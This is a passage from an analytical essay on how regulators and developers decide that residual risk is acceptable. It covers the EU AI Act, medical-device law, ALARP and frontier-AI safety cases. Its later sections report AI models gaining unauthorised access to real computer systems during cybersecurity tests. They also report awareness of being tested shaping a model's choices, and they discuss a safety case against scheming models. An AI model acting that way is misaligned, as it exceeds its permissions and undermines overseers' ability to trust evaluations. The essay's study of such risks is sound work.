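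The drafting history offers some support to both sides. The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and lawmakers dropped that phrase, which suggests they wanted a milder requirement. But the final text also omits the explicit test of reasonableness that the European Parliament proposed for Article 9(5).

Article 9(3) also creates a gap. Read literally, it excludes risks that nobody can reasonably reduce from Article 9, so a provider whose software has a serious flaw of this kind would not have to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Yet these are the risks that most need a decision about whether to sell the product at all. Under ALARP, a risk above the upper limit remains unacceptable even if nobody can reduce it. A court could avoid the gap by holding that the overall residual risk in Article 9(5) includes every risk, but that reading is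 broader than Article 9(3) seems to allow.

Article 9 is therefore better understood as a separate rule with some room for proportionality. A provider that leaves out a feasible design change only because of its cost takes a legal risk, at least until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question.

### How medical-device law settled a similar dispute

Medical device manufacturers have already had this debate. They follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that, like prEN 18228, requires the company to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. The wording of the two standards is almost identical on this point.

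In 2012, EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The annexes to that year's European edition of ISO 14971 explained that this requirement, unlike ALARP, left no room for economic considerations and did not allow manufacturers to simply disregard negligible risks. Article 9(5) differs from ALARP in the same two ways.

Lawmakers cleared up part of the problem in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The regulation still requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but only "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. A manufacturer can therefore leave out a safety measure that would make the device worse for patients, but this definition doesn't cover what the measure costs the manufacturer.

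The medical-device regulation also has a sentence about each hazard and the overall residual risk that is nearly identical to the one in Article 9 of the AI Act. The main difference is that Article 9 doesn't mention benefits. This matters a great deal for the hospital's software, because the provider's best defence is that it injures fewer patients than the old queue. The provider can rely on that comparison under medical-device law, but under Article 9 it would have to argue that "acceptable" includes a comparison with the alternative. That reading seems right, but Article 9 doesn't state it.

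The United States has taken a looser approach. In 2023 its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, but leaves the level of tolerance to organisations, communities, regulators and the norms of each sector. However, NIST says developers should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, for example when severe harm is already occurring.

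| Framework | Who sets the acceptable level | What can justify the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | The provider, subject to later review | Not stated |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | The provider, through its own objective criteria | Society's current values |
| ISO 14971 with EU medical-device law | The manufacturer, with an outside check on most diagnostic software | Benefits to the patient |
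| NIST framework | Organisations, regulators and sectors | The organisation's objectives, within law and sector norms |

NIST's definition fits the hospital's software badly because patients would bear the risk, and the provider's readiness to bear it doesn't show whether the patients are ready to. The definition fits a bank deciding how much of its own money to risk.

### When the provider judges a risk that others bear

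A provider gains from every sale and suffers only part of the harm, so it has a reason to find the remaining risk acceptable. Even when acting in good faith, an engineer who has spent three years on a product will probably look harder for reasons to release it than for reasons not to.

Defenders of the system can point out that Article 9(8) makes the provider produce evidence by testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider whose software misses 0.8% of urgent scans therefore can't wait for that result and then set a limit of 1%. This is a real protection, but the provider can still choose a lenient limit before testing, and the evidence only establishes whether the software meets it.

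Patients could help set the criteria for acceptable risk. A note to the draft standard's definition of consultation describes hearing from affected people as useful when a provider defines its criteria. The hospital's patients might reasonably ask for a stricter limit on missed brain bleeds and care much less about someone with a broken wrist waiting an extra ten minutes.

An outside assessor can object before a product goes on sale. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation known as a notified body must check the manufacturer's work. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, providers may do the assessment themselves. Outside assessment therefore gives less protection to a person whom a recruitment program wrongly rejects than to a patient whose scan diagnostic software might misrank.

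Notified bodies can also miss serious problems. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system, and French authorities stopped the sales only in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies under the old rules had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices. EU law now requires surprise audits, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, which gives it some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

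After release, the provider has to monitor the system and reassess the risk as data comes in. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, a national authority can overrule the provider's judgement and require action on a system it finds dangerous, even if the system complies with every requirement. The weakness of this power is that the authority learns from injuries that have already happened, and only if someone recognises and reports them.

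Liability gives the provider a financial reason to judge the remaining risk honestly. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. A manufacturer can then be liable for injuries from a defect even without being careless. A court can sometimes presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Suppose a fix would cost £60,000 a year and prevent one injury, and the injured patient's losses would come to £200,000. The fix is clearly worth making. But if only one injured patient in ten discovers what happened and wins compensation, the provider can expect to pay £20,000 a year, so it saves £40,000 by doing nothing. Liability makes the fix worthwhile for the provider only if more than 30% of patients succeed:

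60,000 / 200,000 = 0.3

A patient whose scan waited for hours may not know that software ranked it, let alone that the ranking was wrong. The hospital could tell every patient with a delayed urgent scan what the software did. The monitoring record that helps an engineer find the fault would then also help the patient prove a liability claim.

### Accepted and acceptable

Even the public can be wrong to decide that a risk is acceptable. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017), the philosopher Behnam Taebi separates two questions that the word "acceptable" combines: whether people accept a technology, and whether its risks are ethically acceptable. Researchers can investigate the first with surveys, but the second depends on moral questions such as who bears the risk and whether they had a real choice.

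Taebi's main example is a nuclear waste store shared by several countries. People near a proposed site might accept it because their town needs the money. Their agreement wouldn't settle whether it was fair for richer countries to send their waste there, and people born centuries later would have no say in the decision.

Conversely, patients might reject the hospital's software because they dislike the idea of a computer deciding who waits, even though it would prevent two injuries a year. Taebi doesn't think ethicists should simply overrule them. Ethical analysis that leaves out the views of the people affected lacks important evidence, so Taebi recommends adjusting principles, considered judgements and background facts against one another until they fit together.

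Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, which prEN 18228 keeps, mostly addresses the first question because it refers to what people accept. Its reference to society's values partly allows for the second. A provider could still rely on a customer survey and claim to follow the definition while ignoring whether its customers were the people at risk.

### Adding up benefits across different people

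The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has criticised how risk analysts add up risks and benefits. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), he distinguishes two methods. Collectivist weighing accepts a risk if the total benefits to everyone exceed the total risks. Individualist weighing, which he associates with clinical medicine, requires the benefits to each person to outweigh the risks to that person.

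The two methods give different answers in the earlier case of the hospital's new scanner. The software removed the risk for urgent patients on the older scanners but raised it from 1.5% to 5% for those on the new one. This is acceptable under collectivist weighing, because there is one fewer injury overall, but not under individualist weighing, because the patients on the new scanner face more danger and get nothing in return.

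Strict individualist weighing would rule out too much, though. A patient with a broken wrist waits longer whenever a hospital treats brain bleeds first, so even the best triage system would fail this test. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson suggested that each person has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that this right can give way if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Triage can meet this condition because someone with a broken wrist today may have a brain bleed next year and would then benefit from the same rule.

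Whether this also justifies the new scanner depends on how patients end up in it. If the hospital assigns them at random, an urgent patient has a one in five chance of getting the new scanner, so the risk beforehand is

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%

That is lower than the old queue's 1.5%, so everyone who might need an urgent scan starts with a lower risk. If the new scanner serves one district and the older ones serve the rest, people in that district face a 5% risk every time. The total number of injuries is the same in both cases, but only the random version could be said to benefit everyone. Even that version would be hard to defend while the hospital can avoid the extra injuries by not using the software on the new scanner's images.

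### Whether harm to rights can be traded off

Providers must also judge the remaining risk to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The iTeh Standards sample of prEN 18228 defines harm to include any interference with these rights, even if the person affected loses nothing and never finds out. For example, reading a patient's file without permission interferes with the patient's privacy even if the reader does nothing with the information.

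The idea of risk as a combination of probability and severity fits secret surveillance awkwardly. A secret surveillance system interferes with privacy every time it works as intended, so making it more reliable doesn't reduce the harm. Such a system is acceptable only if something justifies the interference.

The draft separates absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, from qualified rights, such as privacy. Nobody may limit an absolute right, even in an emergency, but a qualified right allows interference under certain conditions.

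Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a qualified right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. This test allows trade-offs, but it is stricter than comparing total benefits with total harms. Suppose the provider wants the software to read each patient's full medical history. If nearly all the improvement comes from knowing whether the patient takes blood thinners or has recently hit their head, reading the full history would be unnecessary and therefore unjustified, even if the total benefit to patients far exceeded the loss of privacy.

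European human rights law suggests that even an absolute right does not require zero risk. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not extradite a murder suspect to Virginia because he faced a real risk of inhuman treatment on death row. The court required a real risk, so a remote possibility would not have been enough. In *Saadi v Italy* (2008), it refused to weigh such a risk against the danger a terrorism suspect might pose if he stayed.

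When a risk involves an absolute right, its probability still matters, but benefits can't offset it. These cases concern governments, and private companies don't owe all the same duties, but the reasoning gives a provider a workable rule. If its system creates a real risk of violating an absolute right, that risk is unacceptable no matter how many users benefit.

### Acceptable misalignment

So far, each risk has come from a system with a fixed task. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that keep learning after people start using them. Designers can't list everything such a robot might learn, so many researchers try to align it with human values, hoping it will behave acceptably in situations nobody foresaw. The paper's central claim is that full alignment is "both theoretically and practically impossible", so society should ask which remaining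 misalignment it can accept.

The claim rests on four challenges, which van Lier and colleagues draw from earlier work in philosophy:

| Challenge | The problem | Does it prove impossibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Not everyone can take part in choosing the values | Only if alignment means satisfying everyone |
| Selection | A short list of values is vague, and a long one may contain conflicts | No, though some conflicts may have no agreed answer |
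| Change | Values shift over time | No, if people can update the robot, though updates may come late |
| Technical realisation | Designers may fail to teach the values in full | No, this is a difficulty |

The first challenge comes closest to a proof. If one relative believes a care robot must always tell the truth about a patient's diagnosis, and another believes it must sometimes stay silent, no behaviour can satisfy both when the question comes up. But this only rules out alignment with everybody at once. A robot could still follow one patient's wishes, or rules that both relatives had agreed to accept.

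The paper's own wording also supports a weaker conclusion. The authority "might" not represent all views, and designers "might" not manage to teach the values in all their complexity. These challenges show that nobody can guarantee full alignment, just as a finite number of clean tests can't prove that a risk is zero, but they don't show that something must go wrong.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. As long as designers can't rule out misalignment, somebody has to decide whether to accept the risk. Van Lier and colleagues argue separately that even a closely aligned system can do something unacceptable, which would remain true if alignment kept improving. Suppose one robot brings the wrong cup once in 100 tasks, and another brings the wrong medicine once in 10,000. Most hospitals would prefer the first, even though the second does what people want far more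 often.

For van Lier and colleagues, the remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions. First, it must be limited, which depends on its likelihood and severity, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage is reversible. A low probability is not enough if the harm would be catastrophic. Second, it must be justified, so the people responsible must explain publicly why those who bear the risk should bear it and what redress they have. Van Lier and colleagues apply Taebi's distinction here, because people may accept a robot only because they lack information or alternatives. Third, the assessment must remain open to revision. Their example is a playground that was safe when it opened but whose equipment now burns children's skin in hotter summers.

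These conditions fill a gap in Article 9, under which a provider could meet its own numerical limit while placing the whole risk on the people least able to refuse it. They also shift the decision away from the provider. In the paper's scheme, developers document what the robot can do and what they don't know about it. A group of practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders then decides whether the remaining risk in a particular setting is acceptable, is unacceptable, or could become acceptable with further work. Robots would go to organisations such as hospitals or museums before homes, so that supervisors could stop the trial if something went wrong.

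The problem of authority recurs because somebody has to choose the group's members. The members may also disagree about which risks are justified, for the same reasons that people disagree about values. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and what laws would enforce them, and they have not yet extended the scheme to systems based on language models.

Still, the group has an easier job than a designer trying to encode human values in general, because it only has to agree on what one robot may do in one place. People who disagree about honesty, privacy and the value of life could probably agree that a robot delivering meals on a ward shouldn't be able to open the medicine cabinet.

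## How acceptance works when the possible harm is catastrophic

A robot that delivers meals on one ward can injure only a limited number of people, but developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) also have to consider harms that could kill millions or even end humanity. Engineers usually rate a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity, but this method gives useless results when the severity has no limit.

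Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if releasing a model carried "even a negligible chance" of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is infinity, so no such release could be acceptable.

A rule that treats catastrophe as infinitely bad would also make it impossible to compare safeguards. A one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance would both count as infinite risks, so a developer would have no reason to pay for a safeguard that reduced the first to the second. Withholding the model would carry some chance of catastrophe too, because the model might have helped to stop a pandemic, or a less careful company might release something worse in its place. The rule would therefore forbid every option and give the developer no way to choose.

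An assessor can cap the severity, for example at the death of everyone alive today, but whether the risk counts as acceptable can then depend on the choice of cap.

### Two severity estimates, two decisions

Suppose a company expects a new model to save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and estimates a one-in-a-million chance each year that the model causes a catastrophe. One adviser imagines a catastrophe on the scale of a severe pandemic, and another imagines human extinction.

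| | Catastrophe kills 10 million | Catastrophe kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 8,000 |
| Expected lives saved a year | 500 | 500 |
| Decision | Release | Don't release |

The advisers agree about the benefits and the probability but reach opposite decisions. The break-even point is a catastrophe that kills 500 million people, and no test of the model can establish whether the worst case would kill more or fewer than that. Someone who also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction would put the severity much higher.

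The probability of a catastrophe is also hard to check. Engineers can estimate how often a camera misreads signs by counting its mistakes, but they can't use this method when the first mistake would be catastrophic.

### Whether ALARP helps

Feakins and colleagues propose using ALARP, the British rule for when to stop reducing a risk, to ease the problem. Whoever is responsible for the risk could release the system once the cost of further reducing the risk was grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

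Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the reduction in risk doesn't work if severity is infinite, because any reduction in risk then has infinite value. No cost would be disproportionate, so the developer would have to adopt every possible safeguard.

With a cap, ALARP produces a result, but it depends on the cap. Suppose the company in the example could halve the chance of catastrophe for £1 billion a year and values preventing a death at £2 million.

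| | Catastrophe kills 10 million | Catastrophe kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented a year | 5 | 4,000 |
| Value of preventing them | £10 million | £8 billion |
| Cost divided by benefit | 100 | 0.125 |
| Decision under ALARP | Probably leave the safeguard out | Adopt the safeguard |

A more basic difficulty is that ALARP applies to risks below an upper limit, so someone has to set that limit first. HSE's limit on the risk of death for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. If human extinction had that probability, each person's risk would just meet the limit, but the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year.

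HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, it treats a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident killing at least 50 people as intolerable. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction is

(50 / 5,000) / 8 billion = about 1 in 800 billion a year

The two limits differ by a factor of 80 million. HSE wrote both for industrial hazards, not human extinction, so a company can't settle the question by picking one.

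ALARP is still useful for cheap safeguards. If halving the risk cost only £1 million a year, the company would have to do it under either estimate of severity. But ALARP can't settle whether to release the model while people disagree about the upper limit.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

One way to avoid putting a value on a catastrophe is to describe it and set a maximum acceptable probability for it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this kind of limit with two easier substitutes.

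| Type | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of a harm | Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards | A capability is only a proxy for risk |
| Compute threshold | The computation used in training, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | A very rough proxy, suitable only as a first filter |

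They recommended starting from a risk threshold and working back to a capability threshold. For example, suppose regulators allow a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that criminals use a model to shut down a power grid. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would try, and that a model above a certain level of skill would let 1 in 100 of them succeed. If *s* is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, then

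20 × 0.01 × s ≤ 0.0001

so *s* can be at most 1 in 2,000. That level of skill becomes the capability threshold, and a company may release a model above it only with safeguards that stop at least 1,999 of every 2,000 attempts.

Koessler and colleagues advised companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They wanted risk thresholds to play a larger part as the estimates improved, and thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set those thresholds. At a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024, 16 companies had committed to define when severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define this by capabilities.

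Capability thresholds are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

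These thresholds can be vague too. In a biology and chemistry exercise with the next model, Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the new model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. If nobody sets that number in advance, increases to 20 days and then 30 can each seem modest.

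### The acceptance step in the EU Code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes risk acceptance a separate step. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, and developers can sign it to help show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", the large-scale risks of the most capable models, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons.

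A company that signs this chapter has to divide each risk into measurable tiers. The tiers must be based on capabilities and may also use estimates of the risk itself. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company can define other criteria. It then has to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and whether all of them together are. If not, it can't go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risks enough.

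The Code also requires a safety margin. If a company considers a model dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and knows that its testers may underestimate a model by up to 10 points, it should act at 50. The margin also has to allow for safeguards that fail and for improvements to the model after the test.

This is much more definite than asking a developer to prevent "unacceptable harm", because the company has to stop if it fails its own criteria. But the Code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so the company is again the first judge of its own risk.

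### Threshold and comparative arguments

Some developers set out their reasons for accepting a risk in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier AI developers tend to write them only for the decision to release a model, and to call the model safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made at every stage of its design, as well as by its tests.

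Lee and colleagues classify the arguments used in safety cases. In a threshold argument, the developer estimates the remaining risk and shows that it is below a limit. In one of their examples, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. The logic is fine, but an outsider can't judge the decision without knowing what a score of 0.25 means in injuries or deaths.

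In a comparative argument, the developer shows that the system is no worse than something people already use. Lee and colleagues apply this to a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two officials who scored bids for government contracts. Pairs of officials were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for an official paired with the model. Lee and colleagues set the allowed margin at 5%. If that means five percentage points above the human rate, as their formula implies, the model would have passed even if it and the official had been inconsistent 8% of the time.

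Comparative arguments are attractive for catastrophic risks because the developer only has to show that the new model doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, rather than estimate its absolute probability. But the baseline used for comparison may itself be unsafe.

### How "no worse than the last model" lets risk build up

For systems that change often, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing that the new version shows no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or an alternative system. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any version failing the test.

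Suppose a company updates its scan-ranking software twice and tests each version on 300 urgent scans.

| Version | Urgent scans missed | Significantly worse than the previous version? | Significantly worse than the first version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (1%) | – | – |
| 2 | 6 (2%) | No | No |
| 3 | 12 (4%) | No | Yes |

The miss rate doubles twice, and both updates pass. In a test this small, a doubling from 3 misses to 6 could easily be chance. A bigger test would catch it, but the company might still allow a margin for small declines. If each version may be 10% worse than the last, the tenth update can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original:

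1.1¹⁰ = 2.59

Risk also builds up across releases, even when no version is riskier than the last. If each of 20 releases independently carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 2%. A company that assesses only the latest release will see a risk of 1 in 1,000 each time.

Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Anthropic's biological assessments, where each model is a modest improvement on the last. "The frog continues to boil," he writes, although he thinks this step was probably not the dangerous one.

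Comparing a new version with the previous one is still useful for catching a sudden decline. To catch a gradual one, the developer needs a fixed reference, such as the first version or an absolute limit. It also needs a limit on the total risk from all its releases.

### The DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it has since replaced. The case was about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Its argument has a simple form:

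1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tested this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each worked on it about a day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking whether any remaining credible doubt could change a conclusion. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Then they checked its logic and evidence, looked for "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be false), and wrote three counter-arguments.

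They also had to define "severe harm", because DeepMind hadn't set a cut-off. They chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers found good reason to doubt the first premise. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Causing this damage did not require stealth. Their other example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code, which is less than half of the reviewers' own cut-off.

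On the second premise, DeepMind had tested the model on tasks meant to stand in for the two abilities. Barrett and colleagues considered the results moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the abilities in real use.

DeepMind had also set no numerical target for reducing the risk and no formal level of rigour for the case. The reviewers concluded that, without these, nobody could work out how good the evidence had to be. For example, by the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure are enough to support a limit of 1 in 100 but far too few to support a limit of 1 in a million.

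DeepMind didn't summarise the residual risk, so its overall level was unknown. DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters it called important, but still expected its argument to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues assumed from this that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but found no estimate of them or explanation of why they were acceptable. In their view, nobody can accept a system's residual risk while its safety case has unresolved defeaters.

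The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release, which is harsh if it was only research. They also praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. Outsiders could find the gaps in the argument only because DeepMind had published it.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

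Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's argument about misalignment in eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist.

In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in setting up a test had given them internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported another incident from its own tests.

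In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The company again rated the risk from misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices in 43% of the audit transcripts, which makes the results of Anthropic's behavioural tests hard to interpret.

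METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but the review was not fully independent. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they relied solely on the company's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They add that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

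An outsider can't tell from the word "low" how dangerous a model would have to be before Anthropic refused to release it. The company has released models with that rating, so its limit can't be stricter than "low".

### Numerical limits and false precision

Other industries are more specific about acceptable risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the American nuclear regulator's requirement that designers keep the expected frequency of a large core meltdown below once in 10,000 years. It recommends that the board of a hypothetical government AI project set similar limits, with stricter ones for irreversible harms.

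Setting a numerical risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, after seeing its test results, that they are good enough. Koessler and colleagues also argued that such thresholds would help companies spend their safety budgets consistently and let them replace a safeguard when they found a better one.

Stating probabilities as numbers also exposes disagreements that words can hide. Suppose two readers are told that a model is "very unlikely" to be dangerously misaligned and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. One reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, while the other takes them to mean 0.1% and 80%.

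| | Chance of misalignment | Chance that safeguards fail | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 1% | 40% | 1 in 250 |
| Second reader | 0.1% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

Both could agree with every sentence of the argument while their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 20.

The case against numerical limits is that nobody has the data to apply them. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an estimate of "1 in 40,000" would mostly be a guess, despite looking precise. It would also be easy to manipulate. If an estimate is the product of five uncertain factors, a company that halves each one makes the risk look 32 times smaller. Koessler and colleagues warned that thresholds could encourage artificially low estimates.

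The reviewers of the DeepMind case criticised the lack of a numerical target, but even they mostly judged the strength of its evidence in words rather than numbers. Barrett and colleagues explained that the necessary probabilities would be highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped.

These objections are convincing against precise estimates, but much less so against limits. A society can decide that it won't accept more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of some catastrophe each year, even if nobody can measure that chance well. If the best estimates for a model range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the company hasn't shown that it meets the limit, and calling the risk "low" would hide this.

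The limit therefore has to come with a rule about who has the burden of proof. The company can't release this model if it has to show that the top of the range is below the limit, but it can if critics have to show that the bottom is above it. Putting the burden on the company makes more sense when nobody could undo the harm. Developers would then have to hold back models whose risks they can't yet estimate well, possibly for years. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this consequence and concludes that pauses in development are likely to be necessary.
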